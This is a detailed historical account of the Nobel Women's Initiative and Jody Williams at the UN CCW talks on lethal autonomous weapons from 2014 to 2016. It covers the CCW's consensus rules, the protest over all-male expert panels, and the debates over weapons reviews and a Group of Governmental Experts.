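# The Nobel Women's Initiative at the UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons, from 2014

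## The Initiative, the weapons treaty and the rules of the talks

The Nobel Women's Initiative (the Initiative) is an Ottawa-based organisation of women Nobel laureates, founded in 2006 by six winners of the Peace Prize. It co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. From May 2014 states discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the Initiative took the call for a ban there. The CCW's member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. By the end of November 2026 they had not begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

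### The laureates

The idea for the Initiative came up in Nairobi in December 2004, when governments and campaigners met for the first five-year review of the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. Bernstein (2007), then the Initiative's executive director, recalled that over tea before a public panel, the Iranian laureate Shirin Ebadi suggested to Wangari Maathai of Kenya and others that the women who had won the prize should join forces to support women working for peace and women's rights. Jody Williams, an American laureate, spent the following year talking to the rest of the women laureates. Ebadi, Maathai and Jody Williams founded the Initiative with Rigoberta Menchú Tum of Guatemala, and Betty Williams and Mairead Maguire of Northern Ireland.

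Maathai died in 2011, and Leymah Gbowee of Liberia and Tawakkol Karman of Yemen joined in 2012, according to the Gunda Werner Institute's *Nobel Women's Initiative*. When the Geneva talks opened, the six members were Ebadi, Maguire, Menchú Tum, Gbowee, Karman and Jody Williams, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative's *annual report 2014*. There are now nine members. Maguire is no longer a member, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, Narges Mohammadi of Iran, Oleksandra Matviichuk of Ukraine and the Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk have joined. Tokarczuk is the first member to have won the Literature prize, according to the Initiative's September 2026 announcement, *Nobel Prize in Literature laureate Olga Tokarczuk Joins NWI*.

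The Initiative uses the publicity and access that come with a Nobel Prize to support women activists. It sends delegations to places in conflict, runs conferences, mentors younger campaigners and issues statements. Most of this work is unrelated to weapons technology. In 2014 the Initiative spent about $1.6 million, and its work included a delegation to the Democratic Republic of Congo, an open letter against the Keystone oil pipeline and a group of more than 80 people at a London summit on sexual violence in war. Only one entry in that year's highlights was about killer robots. It covered the campaign's launch in Canada and a joint statement by Nobel Peace laureates calling for a ban. *Highlights of our Work*, the Initiative's longer list for 2006 to 2025, has no entry on the subject.

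### Jody Williams and the founding of the campaign

Williams took on the weapons work because she had already campaigned against landmines. She coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines until 1998 and shared the 1997 Peace Prize with it, in the same year as the treaty the coalition had fought for. Bernstein succeeded her as coordinator before moving to the Initiative, so two people at the centre of the new organisation had run a successful campaign against a weapon. In April 2011, before any coalition on autonomous weapons existed, Williams published an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics* calling for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons".

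Representatives of seven organisations set up the campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. A month later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first long report on these weapons by a non-governmental organisation. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 organisations met there to plan. By then, a steering committee of nine organisations led the coalition and took its main decisions (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). The Initiative and Human Rights Watch each had a seat, and Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch's advocacy director for arms, became the campaign's first coordinator.

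At the launch Williams, speaking for the Initiative, said that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line". The campaign also listed her first among its principal spokespersons. She therefore spoke for both the Initiative and the campaign from the start, which makes it easy to credit the Initiative with the coalition's work or to overlook the Initiative's share in it. The campaign's positions were shared by all nine members of the committee.

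### What the campaign wanted to ban

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. CCW documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them "killer robots". Remotely piloted drones are not included because, as the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* explains, a person still makes the decision to kill. Specialists often classify weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for someone to order the attack. With a human "on the loop", it can act by itself while someone watches and can step in. The campaign opposed weapons with the human "out of the loop".

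When the talks began, most governments saw autonomous weapons as weapons of the future, so the campaign asked for a "pre-emptive" ban. Defining exactly what the ban should cover was difficult. The chair of the third Geneva meeting, in April 2016, still set aside a whole day to seek a working definition.

Campaigners instead called for meaningful human control, the idea that a person must keep real control over each decision to select and attack a target. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because it leaves open how much control is enough. Wareham (2014) noted in *Report on Activities* that the United States preferred its own military's wording, which requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment. That wording sounds similar but lets a military decide for itself what is appropriate.

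### The treaty and its precedents

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention itself holds the general provisions, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. There are five:

- Protocol I bans weapons whose fragments do not show up in the body.
- Protocol II, which states later amended, regulates landmines and booby traps.
- Protocol III prohibits certain uses of incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans blinding lasers.
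- Protocol V deals with explosives left behind after a war.

By April 2016 the convention had 122 member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A ban on autonomous weapons within the CCW would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

Campaigners cite Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, more than any other precedent. States adopted it in 1995, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Third UN meeting opens April 11* (2016) describes it as a ban on a weapon that no military had yet acquired or used. Human Rights Watch had worked for that protocol too. The precedent counters the objections that states never ban a weapon before seeing its effects and that they could not do so in a forum that requires consensus. The parallel is limited, though, because a blinding laser is one kind of device with one effect, whereas autonomy is a property that engineers could build into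 many kinds of weapon, some of which armies already own in less autonomous form.

The CCW's record on weapons already in wide use is much less encouraging for campaigners. In 1996 its First Review Conference produced only a weak amended protocol on landmines. Canada then started negotiations outside the CCW that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, Williams's best-known success. In 2006 the Third Review Conference failed to deal with cluster munitions, and Norway opened a separate process that led to a ban in 2008. These two bans gave the campaigners who came to Geneva precedents for leaving the CCW, alongside the one precedent for staying.

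### How the CCW decides

In this setting, consensus means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN's disarmament office, distinguish it from unanimity. A state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, and can put its reservations on the record. Supporters of the rule argue that arms agreements affect national security, and that governments are more likely to carry out what they have accepted. Critics, with Mexico among the most vocal, answer that it gives each state a veto. Both points are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether the states that dislike a proposal are willing to let it pass.

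The CCW has no obvious way to overrule a determined objector. In its *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the chapter on decision-making is one sentence referring to Article 8 of the convention, and the document contains no voting procedure.

Member states make decisions at an annual meeting, usually in November, or at a Review Conference, which reviews the whole treaty about every five years. Between these meetings, they can refer a subject to experts for discussion. They first did this for autonomous weapons through informal meetings of experts, held once a year from 2014 to 2016. Each meeting lasted a week at most. Outside specialists gave presentations, delegates responded, and the chair wrote a report on his own responsibility. Because the report didn't need states' approval, it was hard for them to block, but it also didn't commit them to anything.

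According to the CCW's *Final report* (2017), the Review Conference of December 2016 replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was to meet for ten days in 2017 and report to that year's annual meeting. The group is "open-ended", which means that every member state can take part, and other states and organisations may attend. Elsewhere in the UN, a group with this name is usually a small panel of appointed experts who advise the Secretary-General. The CCW group's conclusions need consensus, which makes it a more serious body than the informal meetings but also easier to obstruct.

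Each body's mandate, a text agreed by states, sets its task, its length and the result it should aim for. The chair of an annual meeting circulates a draft, delegations bargain over the wording in informal consultations, and the text goes into the final report that the meeting adopts by consensus on its last day. States repeat this process for each new mandate. In November 2014 they renewed the first mandate for one more year in almost the same words, allowing "up to five days" of talks instead of four. In 2023 they gave the GGE two years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The same sentence left open the kind of instrument.

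A government that does not want a treaty therefore has several chances to prevent one, some less conspicuous than others. It can let talks continue but refuse any mandate to negotiate, or it can accept a mandate and later object to the report.

### What an organisation without a vote can do

Non-governmental organisations attend CCW meetings as observers. Under Rule 49 of the 2006 draft they may sit in on public meetings, receive the documents and hand in written contributions, all at their own expense. They may speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. They cannot vote or block a consensus. Under Rules 44 and 45, states may close a session when they negotiate a text, and working groups generally meet in private.

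In practice, non-governmental organisations have often had more access than the rules provide. By the campaign's account, they had attended all sessions since 1995, including informal consultations. The campaign's representatives sat in the room, made statements and circulated papers. They also held side events, which are briefings for delegates outside the official sessions, usually over lunch. Much of the persuading happens there and in conversation with individual delegations, since a diplomat who hears an argument at lunch can repeat it that afternoon as the representative of a state.

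This access depends on the goodwill of states. In November 2015 the campaign's representatives had to leave an informal consultation after the United Kingdom objected to their presence, though the British ambassador later accepted that this set no precedent. In November 2023 Russia objected to observers speaking in formal session at all, according to Varella and Acheson's *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023). A year later Russia again made its agreement to the rules of procedure conditional on limits for observers, so states held the annual meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). Under the consensus rule, a single state can therefore limit who speaks as well as what states adopt.

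### The decision of November 2013

Autonomous weapons reached the CCW's agenda very quickly for disarmament diplomacy. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states replied, and several, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for the CCW to take up the subject. In October sixteen states supported this at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. France was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, and on 11 November its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts.

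*CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the bargaining that followed, over small points that could each have become a reason to object. India asked for and got a phrase tying the talks to the "objectives and purposes" of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the words "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested covering "existing" technologies as well. China, Russia and Belarus asked for other dates. None of the other proposals went into the text, but the states that made them did not block it.

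The campaign spoke in favour of the mandate at the meeting. On 14 November its coordinator, speaking for a coalition that had grown to 44 organisations in 22 countries, repeated the call for a ban and supported the French proposal (Wareham, 2013, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting of States Parties*). Gandenberger names four member organisations that also raised concerns that week: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, IKV Pax Christi and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Gandenberger does not mention the Initiative.

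On 15 November the meeting adopted the mandate by consensus, with the talks extended to four days, from 13 to 16 May 2014. States agreed to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area and to receive a report from the chair. They did not agree to negotiate anything, which probably helped the proposal pass. Even so, Wareham wrote afterwards that nobody could be certain of the result beforehand, because an objection from any one state would have stopped it.

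## The first meeting, May 2014: the laureates' statement and the all-male panels

On 12 May 2014, the day before the first informal meeting of experts opened, Jody Williams released a joint statement by Nobel Peace laureates at a campaign press briefing in Geneva. She had collected the signatures, and that day the Nobel Women's Initiative published the text from Ottawa under the title *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (2014). The laureates called it "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill people without human intervention, and endorsed the campaign's goal of a pre-emptive ban.

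### The statement and its signatories

The laureates worried that governments might go to war more readily if they could send machines and put fewer of their own soldiers at risk. More of the harm would then fall on civilians. They also expected an arms race. Over 70 countries already had drones, they wrote, and many were looking for ways to make them more autonomous. They were also concerned about who would answer for an unlawful killing, whether the commander, the company that built the robot or the company that wrote the software. If nobody could be held responsible, the law would do much less to deter such killings.

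The statement also gave the arguments for autonomous weapons, which were that machines do not tire or take fright, that they keep soldiers out of danger, and that they may cost less than crewed weapons. The laureates responded by citing Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* and Christof Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council, and added no legal argument or evidence of their own. They hedged their predictions, writing that lethal robots would "likely" start an arms race and "might" make war easier. Delegates who had followed the subject would have found little new in the text except the signatories.

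Twenty laureates signed the statement, 14 people and six organisations. The people included all six members of the Initiative, Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four former presidents: Lech Wałęsa of Poland, F.W. de Klerk of South Africa, Óscar Arias of Costa Rica and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. Among the organisations were Amnesty International, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Pugwash Conferences, a body of scientists concerned with disarmament. Some of this support came from inside the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, since Pugwash sat on its steering committee and Amnesty was a member.

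A month later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) gave the figure as "more than 20". It lists Betty Williams, a founder of the Initiative who is missing from the original list, among the signatories. She probably signed after the release, in which case 20 is correct for that day and the total by June was at least 21.

### Williams at the meeting

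The campaign sent 40 people, about half of them women, from 12 member organisations. Ten came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and engineers. One came from the Initiative: Williams, who was then its chair. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN Office at Geneva, opened the meeting by urging delegates to take "pre-emptive action". He credited two people in the campaign by name, Williams and Pugwash president Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief (UN Geneva, 2014).

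Nine non-governmental speakers took the floor on the first afternoon, one for the campaign as a whole and eight for individual members. Williams spoke for the Initiative and presented the laureates' statement.

She also spoke at the last of the campaign's four side events, "The Way Forward", on Friday 16 May. The programme from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) lists her on a panel with Dhanapala and Steve Goose, director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, moderated by Mary Wareham. Ray Acheson edited a daily bulletin on the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, another member of the campaign. In *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, Acheson reported that Goose told the audience no delegation had offered a strong justification for autonomous weapons or said that it was developing them.

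Wareham counted more than 100 delegates at each side event, and there seems to be no other count. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* gives only "100-plus" attendees for the whole meeting, but that must be too low, because the same article reports that 87 countries attended and that the American delegation had eight members. Wareham's figure is therefore plausible, though it comes from the organiser of the events.

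### The argument that robots could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the strongest challenge to the laureates on the first afternoon. He called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that properly developed robots could save civilian lives because they would behave more ethically than human soldiers can. He therefore thought a ban would be premature and might rule out a way of making war less cruel.

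Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered Arkin in a staged debate. The laws of war require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and Sharkey said that after decades of research, machines still could not do this reliably. The laws also require the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which no formula can do and which takes the judgment of an experienced commander. Sharkey added that Arkin was imagining one country using these weapons in limited circumstances, but in practice many countries would have them, and nobody could predict what would happen when their machines met.

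The two men disagreed less about the present than the format suggested. Arkin accepted that nobody should deploy such weapons unless they could comply with the law, and he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and worked out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. They disagreed about what should happen if engineers succeeded in making weapons that could comply, because a moratorium could then end but a ban would remain.

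When the floor opened for questions, Williams asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She added that robots might be inevitable, but giving them decisions over life and death was not. Her question about motives was a good one, but it did not refute Arkin's account of what such weapons could do if built properly. The US delegation offered a partial reply the next day, saying that autonomy in existing systems could already make attacks more accurate and that a future weapon might deactivate itself at the last moment if circumstances changed.

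The laureates' own statement contained a better answer to Arkin. They feared that war would become easier, and that could happen even if robots behaved well. If machines did fight cleanly and cheaply, a government would have even less reason to hold back from using them.

On Wednesday three lawyers, Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli, told the meeting that existing law could deal with these weapons. Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. Sassòli said one advantage of a computer was that it would not commit rape. Heather Roff, a political scientist with the robot arms control committee, objected from the floor that rape in war has often been an instrument of state policy. Acheson (2014), in *Meaningful deliberation*, connected this with an argument by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Carpenter wrote that people who expect robots to commit fewer war crimes are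 comparing them with soldiers whose government wants them to obey the law. If the government orders the crime, a machine without compassion might carry it out more dependably than a soldier.

Five states called for a ban: Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See (the Vatican) on the first day, and Cuba on the last. Wareham and the Arms Control Association list the same five. Ecuador and Pakistan wanted the ban to be a new protocol to the CCW, and several supporters cited the ban on blinding lasers. US officials thought it "premature" to discuss a ban or any other specific measure. Stephen Townley, who led the American delegation, complained that people still pictured a humanoid machine choosing its own targets in a city, when delegates should be considering where the technology was likely to go.

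Most governments were closer to the American position on timing than to the five. Wareham wrote that most delegations thought it too early to say where the talks would lead. The French chair, Simon-Michel, listed four options in his report: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research and a ban. The idea of meaningful human control had much wider support, although India found it vague and the United States thought it missed much of what people do in developing and using a weapon. Pakistan worried that states might adopt it in place of a ban.

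### Eighteen men

All the outside experts who gave presentations were men. Campaigners usually put the number at 18. Moyes (2014), in *Against gender discrimination in global policymaking*, counted 17 experts in 18 slots, but Wareham's account names 18 men, one of whom, Melzer, spoke twice. Mali's ambassador, Aya Thiam Diallo, who chaired a session on the second afternoon, was the first woman to address the meeting from the podium. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Yvette Stevens, chaired another session the next morning.

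The campaign had expected all-male panels, as the provisional agenda of 22 April listed no women as speakers or chairs. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First UN meeting on killer robots*, the coalition offered the organisers its own female experts before the meeting, including Roff, Williams and Bonnie Docherty, the lawyer who wrote *Losing Humanity*.

On the opening day, Norway was the only government to object to the all-male panels. At the end of a long legal statement, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), its delegation said politely that it was "slightly disappointed" to see few if any women among the presenters. It cited Resolution 1325, in which the UN Security Council called in 2000 for more women in decisions about peace and security, and praised the women speaking at the campaign's side events. Williams also protested in the plenary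 that day. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC's world leading female experts*, wrote that Williams "led the charge", telling the meeting how many qualified women she knew.

She was much less diplomatic in an interview with VICE that week. She said the line-up implied that women were incapable of helping to create their own security, which she found offensive. She also argued that men make war and love their weapons, and that women bring a discussion of morality and ethics "that wouldn't be happening otherwise". The reporter doubted this, and Wareham, speaking for the campaign, was not sure one could read so much into the numbers. The meeting itself gave some reason for doubt, since two men, Dominique Lambert and Peter Asaro, gave the presentations on ethics, and both insisted on keeping human beings in control.

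Williams left that argument out of "Even Killer Robots Have a Gender Gap", the article she published in *Foreign Policy* on 11 June. She wrote that the weapons were "not a gendered issue" because they would affect women and men alike. She objected instead that governments had promised in Resolution 1325 to include women and then failed to do so. This case was stronger because it didn't depend on a theory about how women think.

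The article also reported that the organisers had privately told several men from the campaign that there were "no suitable women to fill the slots". When campaigners asked officially, Williams found the answer weak, and officials suggested that they should be pleased to have at least one woman as a moderator. In Sharkey's fuller version of the private explanation, CCW member states had sent in the names of possible experts, and the organisers said that none were suitable women. Both versions come from campaigners, but only Sharkey's puts much of the blame on the governments that made the nominations.

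Neither version is a good defence. During the meeting, Just Security's *Do women have anything to say about autonomous weapons?* listed 28 women who wrote or spoke on the subject. Sarah Knuckey, the human rights lawyer who compiled the list, conceded that men had written much of the published legal scholarship. Many of the women belonged to the campaign, and a chair might have hesitated to fill his panels with advocates of a ban, but Simon-Michel's speakers already included two campaigners, Sharkey and Asaro. The list also included women from outside the campaign, such as the engineer Mary Cummings, who told the Arms Control Association a week later that the debate should rest on "facts, not fear".

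The choice of speakers also affected the argument. After three lawyers in a row said existing law was adequate, Docherty had to point out from the floor that other legal experts disagreed.

### From the protest to the panels of 2015

On 14 May the women in the campaign's delegation met to decide what to do. One suggestion was that men refuse to speak on all-male panels. Article 36, a British member of the campaign, published a pledge to do so on 19 May and asked signatories to send organisers the names of women instead. More than three dozen men signed within days, and the list later passed 50. Most signatories worked for non-governmental organisations or research institutes. Of the 18 men who had presented in Geneva, only Asaro signed, so the pledge by itself could not have stopped governments from finding men to nominate.

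The campaign also lobbied the next chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, writing to him on 14 January 2015 and meeting him on 26 January. Wareham records that the campaign asked him to end the "manpanels" and gave him an eight-page binder of women experts. At the second meeting, in April, ten of the 30 presenters were women, and only one panel was all male.

The protest probably explains much of this change. It countered the excuse that nobody had suggested any women, and at least five of the ten were on Knuckey's list from the year before. Three of those five (Docherty, Roff and the weapons-law researcher Maya Brehm) were campaign members whom the coalition had already put forward in 2014. Biontino had chaired the technical sessions that year, so he knew about the complaint before the binder reached him.

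The Initiative's part in this is harder to measure. Williams made the issue public, in the plenary and then in the press, but the campaign was responsible for the binder and the meeting with Biontino, and Article 36 for the pledge. Norway's objection may have influenced other diplomats more than anything a campaigner said. Biontino, the new chair, might also have invited more women without being asked. He had 30 places to fill instead of 18, so he could add ten women without cutting the number of men, which rose to 20.

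## The meetings of 2015 and 2016: arguing for formal talks

When the second informal meeting opened in Geneva on 13 April 2015, the campaign was pressing for a ban and for the CCW to set up a GGE, which could lead to a sixth protocol. Williams asked for such a group on the Initiative's behalf. A GGE would work from documents in all the official UN languages, and governments would expect it to produce a result. Such groups were part of the treaty's normal way of working, and the CCW had already used them for landmines, cluster munitions and the explosives left behind after wars.

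### Williams's case against waiting

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015) lists about 40 delegates from 13 organisations, and Williams is the only one under the Initiative's name. On the opening Monday, she joined Thomas Nash of Article 36, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham on the lunchtime panel at the first of the campaign's three side events. According to the campaign's flyer, *Time for Swift Action* (2015), the panel would argue for strengthening international law, starting with meaningful human control. It would also discuss who would answer for unlawful killings, a question the laureates had raised in 2014.

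Later in the month, in an interview at The Hague, Williams illustrated that last problem by imagining a drone that decided by itself to blow up a room full of people. "You certainly can't bring the drone to trial", she said in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. She also worried about police forces using such machines for crowd control. The campaign's opening press release, *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (2015), quotes her objecting to machines that take life "on the battlefield or in policing". A CCW protocol could have addressed only the battlefield, because the convention deals with armed conflict.

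Williams (2015) made her fullest argument from that week in *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, an article published on 15 April in the *CCW Report*, Acheson's daily bulletin on the talks. She began by arguing that calling a weapon inevitable discourages people from opposing it, since nobody bothers to challenge what is certain to happen. She countered the claim of inevitability with the campaign's usual precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

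Some governments thought it "premature" to go beyond informal talks because the technology was so complex, an argument she called a diversionary tactic. She argued that one need not be a nuclear physicist to see why states should ban nuclear weapons. Some of the nuclear-armed states that led the research on autonomous weapons were also asking for more time, and their research continued while the diplomats talked. She concluded that the CCW did not have to settle for the lowest common denominator and could act as it had in 1995.

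Her point about delay was strong, because a government developing a weapon loses nothing by waiting. The nuclear comparison was weaker, because delegates in Geneva still disagreed about which machines they were discussing, while everyone knows which weapons a nuclear ban would cover. Not every request for more time was a tactic, either. Algeria told the same meeting that states, especially in the global South, needed longer to consider the subject, and a year later it called for a ban.

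### The dispute over weapons reviews

On the last day, Friday 17 April, 28 states spoke about what should happen next. None opposed further talks, and at least a dozen supported a GGE. Morley (2015) reported in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* that Michael Meier, who led the American delegation, had urged the meeting to work on "increasing our understanding" instead of trying to decide outcomes. The United States did, however, want states to agree in November on a document describing how to carry out a weapons review, perhaps a set of best practices or a political declaration.

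Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its member states to check whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state does this for itself while it is developing or buying the weapon. In Germany a permanent steering group in the defence ministry is responsible, and Japan told the 2016 meeting that its legal team reviews a weapon at each phase of acquisition. (The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this rule.)

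Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom joined the United States in recommending reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons. Reviews were practical because governments could start at once, without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy, and the reviewers would be judging an actual weapon. The Americans said that their document would cover all weapons, that it would not endorse autonomous ones, and that it would be an interim step alongside further talks. The British delegation welcomed a discussion of reviews but was "not convinced" that more guidelines or legislation would be useful, and it preferred another informal meeting to a GGE.

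Williams replied in her closing statement, speaking for the Initiative and her "sister Nobel Peace Prize Laureates". She said that a CCW focused only on transparency and weapons reviews "is not a proper response to tackling the myriad issues" that killer robots raised. She asked states to establish a GGE, according to Wareham's report on the meeting.

The United States had not proposed to do "solely" this. Williams was objecting that an interim step might become the final one. Her fear was reasonable, because governments could have adopted a document on reviews and then said they had dealt with the subject.

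The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in milder terms. It welcomed the interest in reviews but warned that encouraging them was no substitute for considering internationally what legal and ethical limits to set on autonomy. Pakistan went further than either, calling reviews a "purely national exercise". It doubted that the CCW needed to discuss them and feared that the talks might make the weapons look legitimate.

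Human Rights Watch (2015) asked states that already had highly autonomous systems to explain how they kept meaningful human control over them. Its only objection to transparency was that it was not enough on its own. Russia, China, India and Belarus thought it too early to discuss transparency, so the American and European proposals met resistance from governments as well as campaigners.

During the legal session, China had asked why states created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 already required them to review new weapons. A review tests a weapon against existing law, so it cannot settle whether the law should change, which supporters of a ban wanted to discuss. The group Article 36 added that few states complied with the rule, and that states revealed little about their reviews and applied different standards.

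The argument continued at the third meeting, in April 2016, where the chair set aside a morning for reviews and 22 states spoke. The United Kingdom said a ban was unnecessary as long as states made sure a weapon could be used lawfully before they approved it. India asked how many weapons the reviewing states had ever rejected. At lunchtime that day, the campaign held a side event, "Transparency is Not Enough", but Williams was not on the panel.

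Williams made her best argument against reviews in an interview published just after that meeting. In *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, Mitra (2016) quotes her as saying that talk of transparency and Article 36 "makes me want to scream". She described two rival swarms of autonomous jets, one of them Russian. Neither side would tell the other how it had programmed its swarm, so nobody could predict what would happen when they met in battle.

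This made it hard for a review to do what the American and Israeli delegations had told the meeting it should do, which was to make sure an autonomous weapon was predictable and reliable. A state can test only its own weapon, against opponents it can imagine. A defender of reviews could answer that an honest reviewer would then reject the weapon. France came close to saying so when it ruled out developing or using autonomous weapons that could not respect the laws of war in a complex environment. But the government that wanted the weapon would still be judging it.

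### The mandate of November 2015

On 20 October 2015, three weeks before the CCW's annual meeting, Williams issued another statement, this time as a co-founder of the campaign. She wrote that the nine days of talks so far had come "stunningly fast", but she did not believe that more "unfocussed" informal discussion would lead to anything. She repeated the campaign's request for a new mandate for longer, formal talks aimed at an international instrument banning the weapons in advance.

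Williams (2015), in *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate*, also gave a reason to act quickly that was not in her April article. She argued that no military had yet fielded these weapons, so none could claim to need them. Once one military fielded them, its rivals would want them too, creating a "military necessity" that had not existed before. The CCW's record on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions supports her argument.

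States met on 13 November and renewed the mandate for another five days of informal talks, from 11 to 15 April 2016. The text was almost the same as before, but it now said that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", which the Fifth Review Conference would consider in December 2016. In *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed this clause and the fact that no country had tried to block the talks, but it was otherwise disappointed. It had asked for a formal process with two to four weeks of work, and it accused the CCW of taking its usual "go slow and aim low" approach.

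The criticism was fair, but the new clause proved useful. The third meeting, unlike the first two, would have a text to negotiate, and governments content to keep talking would have to say whether they would accept a GGE.

### The third meeting, April 2016

Delegations from 94 countries came to the third meeting, and Williams was again the Initiative's only representative. She briefed UN correspondents on the first day with Wareham and Noel Sharkey. On Tuesday morning she addressed the plenary, as the last speaker from an outside organisation in the general exchange of views. The Initiative spoke for just over six minutes, according to the recording log in UN Geneva's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). It spoke again on Thursday, in the session on human rights and ethics.

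She told Mitra that in her opening statement she had called the confusion over the subject purposeful. Her main example in the interview was the argument about definitions, which had taken up the rest of Tuesday's meeting. She said that negotiators never settle the final definition of a weapon until the end, and that in the meantime it was enough to ask whether a human decided to fire. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert invited by the chair, made the same point about timing to the meeting.

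The United Kingdom took the opposite view, that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". It then defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that would understand what its commander intended and why, a standard hardly any machine could meet. The delegation added that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion. Williams suspected that governments said autonomous weapons did not exist because they wanted to keep their present defensive systems out of any treaty. The British statement fits that suspicion but does not prove bad faith. Williams herself accepted that no human being could react in time to a barrage of incoming missiles, so a ban would have needed to distinguish missile defences from the weapons she opposed.

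By then the chair, Michael Biontino, had begun drafting the recommendations. Wareham noted in her report that copies of his first draft went round the room on Tuesday while the non-governmental organisations were still speaking. Their statements can have had little effect on that version. Biontino wrote three more drafts after consultations on Wednesday evening and over lunch on Thursday and Friday. Campaign representatives attended these consultations, and at the first one Wareham asked for clear language on human control.

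Williams was the featured speaker at the campaign's last side event, "Moving Forward with Momentum", held in the same Friday lunch break as the final consultations. *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer for the week's events, lists shorter remarks by Sharkey, Wareham and Rasha Abdul-Rahim of Amnesty International.

Just before six that evening, states agreed to the fourth draft. It recommended that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended GGE, which would seek agreement on "possible recommendations on options". The group would also work towards a definition and consider a long list of subjects, including two risks the laureates had raised in 2014: an arms race and war becoming easier. The text referred to "appropriate human involvement", a compromise between the campaign's "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate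 levels of human judgment". It also mentioned weapons reviews, a reduced version of the American idea.

Nobody had spoken against a GGE in the general exchange, and most states had supported one. The United States had been cautious but open to it. In his opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) said he wanted the week to "identify recommendations for possible future work". China was unhappy with the final text but was willing to accept it. Russia thought more formal talks were premature and stressed that the recommendations would not bind the conference in December.

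The campaign called the result unambitious, saying the group should aim for more than "options". It supported a GGE "but not at any cost", and suggested that states could take the issue to another forum if the Review Conference let the subject stall. Williams told Mitra that she was "guardedly optimistic" about getting the group, although the recommendation could still be "totally trashed" before December. She was much less hopeful about the CCW itself, because consensus "really means dictatorship by one". She said the landmine ban had succeeded because its supporters left the CCW to negotiate it.

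### The Review Conference of December 2016

The Fifth Review Conference met from 12 to 16 December under Pakistan's ambassador, Tehmina Janjua, whose country had been the first to call for a ban. The campaign's list of supporters of a ban grew from five in May 2014 to 14 in April 2016 and 19 by the end of the conference. Williams held a briefing in Geneva on 15 December.

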